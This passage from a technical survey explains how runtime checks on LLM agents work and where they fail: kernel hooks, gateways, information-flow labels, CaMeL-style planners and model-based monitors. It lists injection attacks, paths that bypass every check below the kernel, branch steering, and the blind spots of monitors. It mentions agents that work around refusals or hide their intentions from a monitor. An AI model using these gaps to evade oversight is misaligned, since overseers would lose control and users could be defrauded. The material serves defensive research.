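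The lowest position for a check is the operating system's kernel. To open a file, start another program or use the network, an ordinary program has to make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. On Linux, engineers can add checks at this point with eBPF. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes eBPF as a way to run small, verified programs when chosen events occur, without modifying the kernel. The place where such a program attaches is called a hook. An agent can't skip a hook by using a different tool, because every tool on the machine depends on the same kernel.

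The four positions give very different views of the Northgate payment:

| Position | What it can read about the payment | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The tool's name, the payee and the amount | Actions that take another route |
| Harness's permission step | The same, plus the session it belongs to | Actions that start outside this step |
| Engine inside the harness | The arguments, and sometimes the conversation | The same, plus tools nobody connected to it |
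| Kernel | Which program opened a connection, and to what address | Functions that run entirely in the harness's memory |

The kernel sometimes has more information about an action than a check on tool calls does. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares a tool-call check with a kernel-enforced sandbox. When an agent sends data to a web service, the tool-call check can read the service's name and the message, while the sandbox gets only the destination. But when an agent reads a file, the tool call contains only the path that the model wrote, while the sandbox gets the path after the system has resolved it. If "orders/1042" is a shortcut to a payroll file, only the resolved path shows that the agent is reading the payroll file.

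A firm that rents an agent from a software vendor may be unable to use any of these positions, since it controls neither the network, the program nor the machine. Errico proposes a hook on the vendor's side that waits for the customer's decision before any tool runs. The customer then has to trust the vendor to call the hook every time.

### The gap between system events and their meaning

A rule in the kernel can't enforce the cap of 5,000 because the connection to the bank is encrypted, and payments of 4,800 and 5,200 look the same from the kernel. Researchers call this difference between what is recorded about an event and what the event means the semantic gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts agents with web browsers, where the operating system controls which files the browser may write and the browser controls which sites receive its cookies. Each layer enforces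 the rules it has the information to check. An agent turns a general instruction directly into low-level actions, with no such layers in between.

Even a simple permission takes work to translate into rules about system calls. *ClawLess* (2026) gives the example of permission to read a file. Linux has several system calls for opening a file, including near-duplicates kept for historical reasons, and some calls need different permissions depending on their arguments. If an engineer leaves out a call, the rule doesn't cover files opened with it.

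*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a kernel monitor with three settings for each file. A person can allow access, deny it, or allow it but block whatever reads the file from using the network afterwards. The third setting resembles limit (d), which bans email to outsiders after the agent has read bank records. But if the owner applied it to those records, the agent could no longer pay anyone after reading them, because payments also need the network.

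Under Errico's specification for agent controls, a kernel monitor isn't sufficient on its own, because it can block a forbidden address or file but can't determine whether an action fits what the user asked for.

One way to recover the meaning is to record both sides and match them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) copies the agent's exchanges with its model before encryption, and records the system events of the agent's process and every process it starts. It links an event to a model's reply if the event follows within a fraction of a second, or if the same file name or address appears in both. A second model then reads the linked record and checks it for problems. In one test, a hidden instruction led a coding agent to send a system file to a stranger. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack. This was a single case. AgentSight also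 only observes, so it would have reported the theft without stopping it.

### Effects that tool calls don't show

Shi and colleagues designed Progent to check tool calls because "all external effects of an agent occur through them". This is true by construction on AgentDojo, where they tested it, since every tool there is a function with a fixed effect in a simulated world. It is also nearly true of an invoice agent whose only tools are a bank, a mailbox and a register of orders.

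A coding agent usually has a tool that runs commands, which makes it only weakly true that every action goes through a tool call. A command may run a script that changes files, starts other programs and opens connections. These actions all result from a tool call, but a check on that call examines only the script's name. Some coding harnesses also make edits without any tool call, by extracting them from the model's ordinary reply and applying them to the user's files.

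### Fifteen paths and eight designs

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, tried to measure how much a check covers in each position. They list 15 paths from a model's decision to an effect, such as calls to remote tools, commands that the harness starts, direct network connections and work passed to another agent. They define eight designs. One has no control, three use a gateway, three put the check inside the harness (one of them with a gateway in front), and one puts it in the kernel.

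For each path and design there are three main outcomes. An action is checked if it crosses an enforcement point. It is prevented if something outside the policy stops it, such as a block on network traffic. Otherwise it bypasses the check and takes effect without any rule applying to it. For some combinations of path and design, the outcome depends on the installation.

By this analysis, a plain gateway is certain to check only one path of the 15, and a gateway that also handles tools on the same machine checks three. Each design inside the harness checks five. A kernel check could cover 13. Five paths bypass every design below the kernel:

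- operations that the harness's own process carries out directly
- requests to an intermediary program on the same machine
- work that the agent hands to a scheduler or background service
- processes that continue after the tool call has ended
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

Combining the designs below the kernel can add coverage, although Toyoda and colleagues conclude that it adds only information. In their own analysis, a gateway with a block on other network traffic prevents direct connections, which checks inside the harness miss. A firm that used both would check or block six paths. Their conclusion does hold for the combination they tested, a gateway in front of a harness with its own permission step, which checks the same five paths as the harness alone. It also holds for the five paths that none of these designs checks.

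To test the analysis, the researchers replayed 15 fixed actions through a real harness, with no model involved. Seven were tool calls. The other eight directly wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or accessed credentials. A separate eBPF sensor recorded what happened on the machine, and the researchers compared its record with the decisions each control reported. A run could begin only after the control had refused a test action, so a control that had started but wasn't yet working couldn't distort the results.

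| Design | Seven tool calls | Eight other actions |
|---|---|---|
| No control | All bypassed | All bypassed |
| Gateway | Only calls to remote tools checked | All bypassed |
| Gateway and network block | Only calls to remote tools checked | Two prevented, six bypassed |
| Gateway for all tools, and network block | All checked | Two prevented, six bypassed |
| Any of the three designs inside the harness | All checked | All bypassed |
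| Kernel, using a system called ActPlane | All bypassed | Seven checked, one bypassed |

The gateway in most of these runs came from Microsoft's toolkit. Repeating the plain gateway test with a second harness gave identical counts, which suggests that the check's position matters more than the harness.

The 15 actions test only four of the 15 paths. The runs tested only one of the five paths that bypass everything below the kernel, direct operations by the harness. The conclusions about the other four are reasoned from the designs. The list of paths may also be incomplete, since the researchers compiled it in discussion with two AI models and don't prove that it covers everything. "Checked" means only that the control made a decision, so a control whose rules permitted every action would get the same score as one with good rules.

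### What coding projects ask of their agents

Wide coverage in the kernel is useful only if people's rules can be applied there. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, examined this before building the system that appears in the last row of the table. Many software projects contain a file of instructions for coding agents. The researchers collected these files from 64 popular projects and split them into 2,116 statements, of which 64% were policies and the rest descriptions. They sorted the 1,361 policies by what a check would have to examine:

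| What a check must examine | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain a change before making it |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Use one kind of variable declaration |
| A single system event | 29% | Never push code to the main branch |
| Several events, in order or linked by data | 16% | Run the tests before committing |

The last three groups make up the 83% of policies that a system could observe in some form. ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents, so it targets only the last two groups, which contain 607 policies, or 45% of the total.

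Of the policies a system could observe, 73.6% depend on facts that aren't in their text. For example, a system can't check "Run the tests" until somebody finds out which command runs the tests in that project. The share is 95% among policies that span several events, which also need the most memory to check.

Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and people reviewed a sample of 100. Most of the projects also build AI agents. A small firm would have more rules about money and fewer about source code, and the kernel has less information about money.

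### Rules that an agent writes and the kernel enforces

An agent that has read the project already knows which command runs the tests. ActPlane therefore lets the agent write the concrete rule, which the kernel then enforces. For a project in Python, the rule about tests could look like this:

```
rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
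  because "Run pytest, then commit again."
```

A commit records a set of changes in the project's history. The rule stops the agent's commits unless the tests have finished successfully since the last change to a Python file. Suppose the agent edits a Python file, runs the tests successfully, edits the file again and tries to commit. ActPlane stops the commit because the second edit came after the tests. If the agent reruns the tests and they pass, the next attempt succeeds. The rule also applies to commits made from a script, because the kernel still has to start the git program.

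A rule can have one of three effects. "Block" refuses a system call before it takes effect, and the agent can try something else. "Kill" ends the process just after the operation. That is early enough to stop a commit, since the program has only just started, but it would be too late to stop a message that has already left the machine. "Notify" lets the action proceed and sends the agent a reminder. When a model translated all 607 policies into this language, 66% of the resulting clauses used "notify" and 5% used "kill".

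An agent that writes its own rules might write weak ones, so ActPlane arranges them in a hierarchy. Each agent works in a domain D, and a sub-agent can have a domain of its own beneath its parent's:

policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)

The agent can add to the local part but can't remove or weaken any rules it inherits, including any that a person or another program loads before the agent starts. An attacker who controls the agent can make the agent's own rules useless, but the inherited rules stay in force. Code in the kernel checks every addition and rejects any that would switch on an exception in an inherited rule.

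A rule that names a program doesn't match a different program with the same effect, and the hierarchy can't fix this weakness. Other rules can still apply to the different program's file and network operations.

### How well ActPlane worked

Zheng and colleagues chose 38 of the 607 policies and had a model write five traces for each, or 190 in all. Two of the five obeyed the policy, though one of these was written to look like a violation. The other three broke it, one in a direct tool call, one inside a script, and one behind a command that looked harmless. They replayed each trace, let an agent continue for up to five steps, and used a model to judge the result. A violation counted as resolved only if the agent then went back to obeying the policy.

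| System | Correct outcomes | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant traces wrongly disturbed, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that judges each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane leads mainly on violations inside scripts and behind harmless-looking commands. The three systems that work on tool calls scored close to zero on violations behind harmless-looking commands. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations. The size of the gap therefore depends on the mix of traces, and Zheng and colleagues designed two thirds of the violations to take effect indirectly. The gap would be much smaller in a firm whose agents seldom run scripts.

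The fourth row shows the effect of explaining a refusal. In that version, the kernel detected 75.4% of violations, almost as many as the 77.2% for full ActPlane, but the agent received only a generic refusal. It then complied after 31% of detections, compared with 98% when the refusal stated which rule it had broken and what to do. An agent that reads "permission denied" may mistake it for a technical fault and try to work around it.

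Explanations also seem to disrupt compliant work. ActPlane wrongly disturbed 18 of the 76 compliant traces, while the version without explanations disturbed one. Zheng and colleagues blame 17 of the 18 on rules that were too broad, but that can't fully explain the difference if both versions used the same rules. A broad rule with the "notify" effect probably does nothing when there is no message to send, but with a message it can turn the agent away from permitted work.

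The researchers let the translating model revise its rules once after seeing the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to resolve, and ActPlane then handled 26 of them correctly. Because this test reused the traces the model had just studied, it shows that the rules can be repaired but doesn't measure how well the repaired rules would work on new cases.

A separate test used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that tempt an agent into doing something unsafe. A model wrote the rules from the task description alone, before the agent began. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane prevented this in 78 of them. In the other 28, the harm was in the wording of a message, the contents of a file, or another service such as a database, none of which the hooks could inspect. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely without it.

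How much ActPlane slows a program depends heavily on what the program does. With 32 rules loaded, it slowed a replay of an agent's tool actions by 1.9% and a large software build by 6.5%. Cui and colleagues, who compared ActPlane with their own monitor, measured slowdowns of 33% to 61% on a virtual machine and 137% to 179% on a physical one, but their tests did little except read files. Zheng and colleagues themselves measured 0.58 microseconds to open a file normally and 6.92 with 32 rules, so a program that only opens files will slow down a great deal. An agent spends most of its time waiting for a model to reply, so slower file access adds a smaller share to its total running time.

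### Why ActPlane missed eight of fifteen actions

ActPlane's hooks missed eight of the 15 actions in the guardscope run. This result and those on the 190 traces seem at odds because the two tests contain different kinds of action. The rules behind the traces come from coding projects. When Zheng and colleagues translated all 607 rules, 60% of the hooks they needed were for starting programs, 37% were for writing files, and under 1% were for network operations. In guardscope's workload, seven of the 15 actions are tool calls, and ActPlane missed all seven. The other eight are direct operations, which are closer to what coding rules describe. ActPlane missed only one of these, a network transmission of a type that its hooks don't cover.

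Both results are therefore credible. The figure of 13 paths describes what a check in the kernel could cover if engineers attached a hook for every kind of operation, and ActPlane has hooks for only some of these operations. Cui and colleagues found a related gap when they tested ActPlane against the 19 security properties they had set for their own monitor. ActPlane passed nine. One reason it missed the other ten is that it has no check when a program sends data over a connection that is already open. Cui and colleagues caution that some of the ten misses reflect different aims rather than faults.

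Guardscope's run may also understate what ActPlane can do. ActPlane's kernel programs failed to load on two of the Linux versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried. On the version that worked, ActPlane ran in a mode that, going by Zheng and colleagues' description, supports "kill" but not "block". The run did include one refusal, in which ActPlane killed a program as it started.

The harness designs checked the seven tool calls and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions, so together they would have covered 14 of the 15. The tool calls matter most for the invoice agent because its payments and emails are requests to remote services. A kernel monitor like ActPlane would do little by itself to enforce limits (b) and (c).

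### Comparing system calls with the user's request

ActPlane needs someone to write its rules, whereas Argus, built by Kashyap and colleagues, derives permissions from the user's request. If a user asks an agent to fix a test in one folder, Argus permits changes to files there. If the agent tries to send data elsewhere or change a file outside the folder, the kernel holds the operation until Argus allows or rejects it. A small language model decides unclear cases. If Argus rejects the operation, it ends only the process that attempted it, and the agent keeps running.

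Argus was tested on 126 attacks that hid instructions, mostly in material the agent would read. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, it reduced the attacks' overall success rate from 97.3% to 38.9%. Attacks that made the agent run commands fell from 100% success to zero, but attacks that arrived in search results fell only from 100% to 80%. The semantic gap mattered for the search-result attacks because the file reads and web requests they caused looked like the agent's normal work. Claude Opus 4.7 refused most attacks by itself, and Argus reduced their success rate from 8.1% to zero.

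The four models Kashyap and colleagues tested completed almost as many tasks with Argus as without it. False alarms ranged from none with two of the models to 28% of harmless runs with GLM-5.2. Argus runs only on Linux, and it tracks only one agent and the processes it starts, so it can't connect the actions of several agents that run as separate programs. Like Progent, it doesn't guarantee protection against attacks that use only permitted operations, such as a forged invoice.

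### Leaving the agent a single route

A gateway can read a payment amount but covers few paths. Several designs combine it with the kernel, which covers many paths but can't read the amount. They use the kernel to force actions through a check that can interpret them. In *Stop Means Stop* (2026), the kernel blocks a tool's process from every network address except that of the gate, where the policy check takes place. The kernel rule is simple because it only compares one address and needs no information about payments.

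*AgentKernel* (2026) reverses the order. It first checks the tool call, its purpose and where its inputs came from, and works out which system calls the tool should need. An eBPF program then blocks the tool, and everything it starts, from making any other system calls. If the list is narrow enough, a tool that does more than its description suggests will fail at the first extra operation.

*Kairos* puts its monitor where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment, and checks outgoing events whichever tool produced them. This works only if data has no other way in or out. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) connects this condition to complete mediation, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. The principle matches Anderson's requirement that no program bypass the check.

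The owner of the invoice agent could enforce the cap in the gateway and use a kernel or network rule to let the agent's machine connect only to the gateway. She could also store the bank credential only in the gateway, so that a connection that got past the network rule still couldn't make a payment. These measures cover payments and emails, which have to leave the machine. If the firm's ledger is a file on the same computer, the agent can change it without using the network, so the harness or the kernel has to check that change.

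## Tracking where data came from

A gateway can read the account number in a proposed payment, but it cannot determine whether the number came from the firm's supplier register or from a stranger's email. Alhindi's kernel had the same limitation, because a capability for send_money allows payments to any recipient. Information-flow control tracks where data came from by attaching labels to the data. It updates the labels as programs copy and combine the data, and checks them when data leave the firm or cause an action.

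### Labels and how they combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data. An integrity label marks it as trusted (T), or as untrusted (U) if an outsider could have written or altered it. One record can contain both trusted and untrusted data. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the bank writes the dates and amounts, but whoever sends the money writes the description.

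If z is made from x and y, its label has to respect both:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The operation ⊔, called a join, keeps only the readers on both lists and gives U if either input is U. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an agent that answers email for a user called Alex. The agent reads a preview of sales figures from Priya and a message from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures. A reply that draws on both emails has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. The labels prevent this leak even though nobody has attacked the agent.

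Costa and colleagues' system checks labels just before a tool call, using two basic rules. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context and the arguments that matter are trusted. The agent may send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers.

### The label version of the email rule

The automaton for limit (d) refuses every email to an outsider once the agent has read bank records. With labels, the owner can instead list only her staff as allowed readers of the bank records, and refuse an email if any recipient isn't on the email's list of allowed readers.

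| Email to a supplier | History rule | Label rule |
|---|---|---|
| A question about an order number, after the agent has read bank records | Refused | Allowed |
| A summary of the bank records | Refused | Refused |
| An old bank statement from the orders folder, before the agent opens the bank records | Allowed | Refused, if the copy kept its label |

The label rule permits the harmless question and catches the stray copy because the label is attached to the data rather than to the place where the agent found them.

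### Why a language model spoils the advantage

Tracking where data came from is straightforward in an ordinary program. If the program builds an email from the invoice number alone, an interpreter can determine that no bank data went into it. A language model produces each word from all the text in its context, and nobody can reliably tell which passages affected the output. The safe assumption is that everything the model writes depends on everything it has read. Once bank records enter the context, every email the model writes is labelled as readable only by the staff, and the label rule blocks the same emails as the automaton. The kernel labels of Zheng and colleagues follow files and processes, but they can't separate two sentences inside a model either.

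Integrity labels cause more problems. The invoice agent starts each job by reading an outsider's email, which makes its context untrusted, so it can never pay anyone. Researchers call this build-up of restrictions label creep. Costa and colleagues measured its effect on GPT-4o in the AgentDojo benchmark. When the whole context shared one label, enforcing the policies cut the share of banking tasks completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, and of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20%.

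One response is to remove text before the model writes. In *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a screener picks the passages that matter for the next step. The system combines their labels and blanks out any passage whose label is more restrictive than the combined one. If the agent is emailing a question about an order number, the screener can keep the invoice and drop the bank records, and the email may go out. The model can't copy text it never received, but if the screener chooses badly, the agent may lack information it needs or the user may get an unnecessary question.

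Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policies in 629 AgentDojo cases, while the agent lost less than 2% of its usefulness. In a separate test of accidental leaks, it ran the same calls without confirmation that a perfect labeller would have on all but one task. But it would still require the owner to confirm every invoice payment whose amount came from an email, because the payment depends on that text.

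### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts: a privileged model, a quarantined model and an interpreter. Suppose the owner writes "Pay Northgate's latest invoice." The privileged model receives her request, but not the email, and writes a short program:

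```
email = latest_email(sender="Northgate")
bill = quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", email)
pay_supplier(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The interpreter runs the program line by line and records where each value came from. On the second line, the quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in the two fields.

Suppose a thief has added "Our bank details have changed" and a new account number to the email. The quarantined model may well return the thief's account. But the interpreter has recorded that bill.account came from an email. Before running the third line, it checks the owner's policy, which accepts accounts only from her or from the supplier register, and blocks the payment. No wording in the email can change this, because the interpreter checks the account's recorded origin and doesn't read the text.

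A better program would take the account from the register:

```
supplier = supplier_register("Northgate")
pay_supplier(account=supplier.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The account is now trusted. The amount is still untrusted, but the policy can accept one up to the cap of 5,000. If Northgate really has changed banks, the payment goes to the old account until someone confirms the change and updates the register.

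Because the program exists before the agent reads anything, software can inspect it in advance. *CaMeLoT* (2026) expresses CaMeL's policies in a logic for describing sequences of steps and can check 22 of the 28 policies written for AgentDojo before the program runs. The other six depend on information available only while the program runs.

### FIDES: hiding text from the planner

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, lets its planning model choose one step at a time. It hides any data that would make the planner's context less trusted. The Northgate payment would go like this:

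1. The planner requests the email. The harness stores the body in a variable labelled U and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to extract the amount. The answer goes into a second variable, also labelled U.
3. The planner looks up Northgate in the register. The account is trusted, so the planner can see it.
4. The planner calls pay_supplier with the account and the name of the second variable. The harness fills in the amount, checks the labels and makes the payment.

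The planner hasn't read any untrusted data, so its decision to pay counts as trusted. It can open the first variable and read the email, but doing so makes its context untrusted, and the payment then fails the check.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, pairing each task with every attack goal from the same setting. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. Hiding text reduced this to 21, and also enforcing the policies reduced it to none. With both in place, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks, depending on the setting. On average, this was 8 percentage points more than an agent with one label for its whole context completed. With o1, a reasoning model, the difference was 16 points.

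The labels in this experiment favoured FIDES, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. An owner has no list of the fields that attacks will use. The variables also hid only untrusted data, not secret data, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether FIDES would allow the harmless emails that limit (d) blocks. In principle it could, by keeping the bank records in a variable that the planner never opens.

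*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extended FIDES by giving the planner information about the labels and policies, so that it could avoid steps the policies would block. With o3-mini, the agent completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human intervention, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

### When the email decides the next step

An agent can plan its steps from a request like "Pay Northgate's latest invoice", but "Deal with what the caterer's email asks for" leaves the steps unknown until something has read the email. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are of the second kind. *Trident* (2026) introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on untrusted text, which also contains the attacker's instruction. The paper also presents a system called Trident, in which an isolated model answers the planner's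 questions about untrusted text. The planner receives an answer only if it comes from a fixed set of possible values, such as yes or no. Free text stays in variables that the planner can pass to tools but can't read. A third model writes the policies from the user's request.

The table gives results for GPT-4.1. For systems that ask a person, the researchers granted every request, which is the worst case for security.

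| | AgentDojo: tasks done under attack | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: cost per run | ReplanInject: tasks done under attack | ReplanInject: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9% | 34.1% | $0.012 | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | $0.034 | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 26.8% | 0.1% | $0.025 | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0% | 3.1% | $0.026 | 36.6% | 6.5% |
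| Trident with approvals | 64.0% | 0.1% | $0.119 | 54.2% | 4.1% |

CaMeL finished 116 of its 1,215 ReplanInject runs with this model. In 574 others, its policy blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data, and in 377 the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an undefended agent's, but the newer test's results are hard to reconcile with that. Without any attack, CaMeL completed 42.3% of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4.1, while the undefended agent completed 82.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the undefended agent resisted every AgentDojo attack, so CaMeL had none left to prevent, and it completed 40 percentage points fewer tasks. On ReplanInject, however, 12.9% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent with Sonnet 4.5, and none succeeded against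 CaMeL.

Trident's designers wrote the benchmark on which their system does well, so its lead deserves some caution. Trident also doesn't lead in every case. With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of ReplanInject tasks under attack, while Trident completed 64.4%. The low scores of CaMeL and of FIDES without approvals are more convincing, since they follow from how those systems are designed. The researchers chose four models well behind the current ones because the latest models resist most of these attacks unaided.

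One ReplanInject task is close to the invoice agent's work. The user asks the agent to choose the cheapest equipment offer that can meet a deadline, and to pay the supplier's usual account. A note in one of the two offers gives a different account. Trident's planner receives only a yes or no on whether each offer can meet the deadline, while the price stays in a hidden variable. It then queries which of six past transactions went to the chosen supplier and takes the account from that one. The note can distort these answers, but it can't supply an account number. Trident paid the right supplier in all three runs, though it requested the user's approval in two of them. The undefended agent paid the attacker all three times, and CaMeL never completed the task.

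### Removing a label on purpose

If labels only became stricter, the owner could never tell a supplier that its payment had cleared. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that this tightening, known as label creep, can make agents unusable unless someone devises safe, automatic rules for relaxing labels. Relaxing a secrecy label is called declassification, and marking untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement.

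The main danger is that an attacker triggers the release of secret data. Costa and colleagues therefore describe a policy that lets an agent send such data out only if it decided to do so in a trusted context, where no hidden instruction could have influenced the decision. This policy is looser than limit (d), because an agent that had read nothing from outside could still misunderstand the owner and email the bank records to a supplier.

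A system can also limit how much information gets through. FIDES can add a type to each label, such as yes-or-no, a choice from a list, or free text. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer taken from an untrusted email, since one bit can't contain an account number, but block a sentence from the same email. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their experiments because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

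Kolluri and colleagues let the agent ask its user to endorse a document. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But the endorsement covers the whole email, including any white text on a white background that the user didn't notice. They offer no equivalent for releasing secrets. They argue that whether to release private information depends on the situation, which a person can judge better one call at a time. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similarly narrow release, valid once, for one sender, one destination and one exact text.

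Letting a model decide whether an output is safe to release is riskier. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a separate model to compare a proposed output with the protected records and either declare it safe or block it. The paper reports very low leakage but acknowledges that a mistake by this model could release private data.

### Influence through choices

Labels on values miss what an agent reveals by its choices. If it promises payment on Friday only when the balance is high, for example, the promise reveals that the balance is high. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers the direct movement of secret data but not inferences from which tools the agent called. Costa and colleagues rejected a stricter guarantee that would cover such inferences, because it would essentially ban every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. CaMeL has a related difficulty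 because its programs are written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features such as exceptions, which redirect a program when something fails, make strong guarantees about information flow hard to give. It proposes using a simpler language built for the purpose.

Untrusted data can also steer a program's choices. Suppose CaMeL's program pays an invoice at once if it is overdue and otherwise asks the owner. A thief who writes "overdue" on an invoice gets paid without the owner being asked. Researchers call this branch steering. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, makes explicit that the guarantee stops untrusted data from adding a new branch to the plan but not from selecting one the plan already contains.

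How much protection that gives depends on how many branches the plan has. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo have about four branches on average, while plans for operating a computer through its screen have about 40.

Trident puts a number on this influence. An answer with n possible values can carry log₂ n bits. The system charges each such answer to a budget β, and charges signals of success or failure to a second budget σ. An attacker can then select among at most

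2^(β+σ)

different courses of action. The equipment purchase used 10.8 bits of the first budget and 4 of the second. Budgets of exactly that size would permit up to about 28,500 courses of action, which is a loose limit for one payment. A single bit is also enough to do harm if it selects a harmful action that the policy allows. The budgets never ran out in the main experiments, and the researchers credit their results to the hidden text, the policies and the user's review.

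### Correct labels and wrong payments

An integrity label records who could have written something, not whether it is true. Suppose Northgate sends a real invoice of 4,800 for boxes it never delivered. The account comes from the register and is trusted. The amount is untrusted but under the cap, and the owner asked the agent to pay Northgate's latest invoice. Every label is correct, but the payment still goes through and breaches limit (e). A policy that also required a trusted entry in the delivery book would stop the payment, though that entry could be wrong too.

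An agent can also act badly on trusted data alone. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. When Costa and colleagues ran it, the agent could see the amounts and dates, but the descriptions were in variables it hadn't opened. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision, even though the agent hadn't read the description that would have shown whether the payment was suspicious.

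All of this works only if the labels are right. GitHub's tool server, which Microsoft helped to extend, labels files from public projects as untrusted and files from private projects as trusted. That would stop the attack Alhindi described, in which a public comment led an agent to copy private data into a public project. It would not help if an employee pasted a stranger's text into a private file, because the text would then be labeled as trusted.

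Text that an agent saves and rereads later is especially easy to mislabel. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents a tool that looks for influence through paraphrases, decisions and stored memories. On 400 test scenarios, it was substantially better than FIDES at detecting when data from a risky source had reached a sensitive action. It works on records of finished runs, so it can find a leak but not prevent one.

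As a precaution, Trident treats anything an agent wrote during earlier tasks as untrusted. For the invoice firm, that would include any ledger entries the agent made the day before. If the owner wants a trusted list of paid invoices to check against, ordinary software will have to write it from the bank's confirmations.

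## Monitoring by models and approval by people

Suppose the owner tells her invoice agent, "Clear up the Northgate account before Friday's audit." She probably wants it to pay what is due and file the paperwork. But the agent might also pay an invoice she is disputing, or delete two years of the supplier's emails. Both actions could comply with her five limits, even if every label on the data is correct. She would like a sixth limit, "do nothing I would object to", but nobody can write that as an exact rule because it depends on what she meant. So a language model or a person has to judge the action.

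### What a model-based monitor reads

A model-based monitor is a second model that receives a record of the agent's behaviour and a question about it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of those decisions instead. Fixed rules first allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project's folder, which the user can review later. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and creating sub-agents.

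For each of these actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so the agent can't win approval with a claim like "the user already agreed to this". It also removes the results of tool calls, because hidden instructions usually arrive in them. When the engineers put the explanations and results back, the classifier did worse on a test of agents that exceed their instructions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

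Because the results are removed, this classifier can't tell whether the account number in the invoice agent's proposed payment came from the supplier register or from a forged invoice. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to prompt injection. A firm could compensate by using the labels that information-flow control provides, which record where the number came from without repeating the attacker's text.

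A sub-agent receives its parent's instruction as if a user had written it, so every task will look authorised to a monitor that reads only the sub-agent's record. Auto mode therefore also runs the classifier when the parent delegates the work, while the user's real request is still in the record, and again when the sub-agent finishes, in case something the sub-agent read has misled it.

Other monitors read the agent's reasoning, the text a model produces while it works out what to do. The reasoning may reveal a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless. Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a monitor of this type for the company's internal use of agents. The monitor flagged 72% of a set of artificial reasoning samples that contained misbehaviour. In some of the samples it missed, the model had considered a harmful action and then rejected it. A monitor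 that reads only actions would have had nothing to find in those samples, but it could catch a model that hid its intentions and then did something forbidden.

### From a question to a decision

A classifier can't give consistent answers if it is asked only whether an action is dangerous, because the question is too vague. The prompt for Anthropic's classifier contains more than twenty rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside and switching off logs, and a short list of exceptions. It also instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent decided for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of branches. By the same rule, "Clear up the Northgate account" wouldn't authorise it to delete Northgate's emails.

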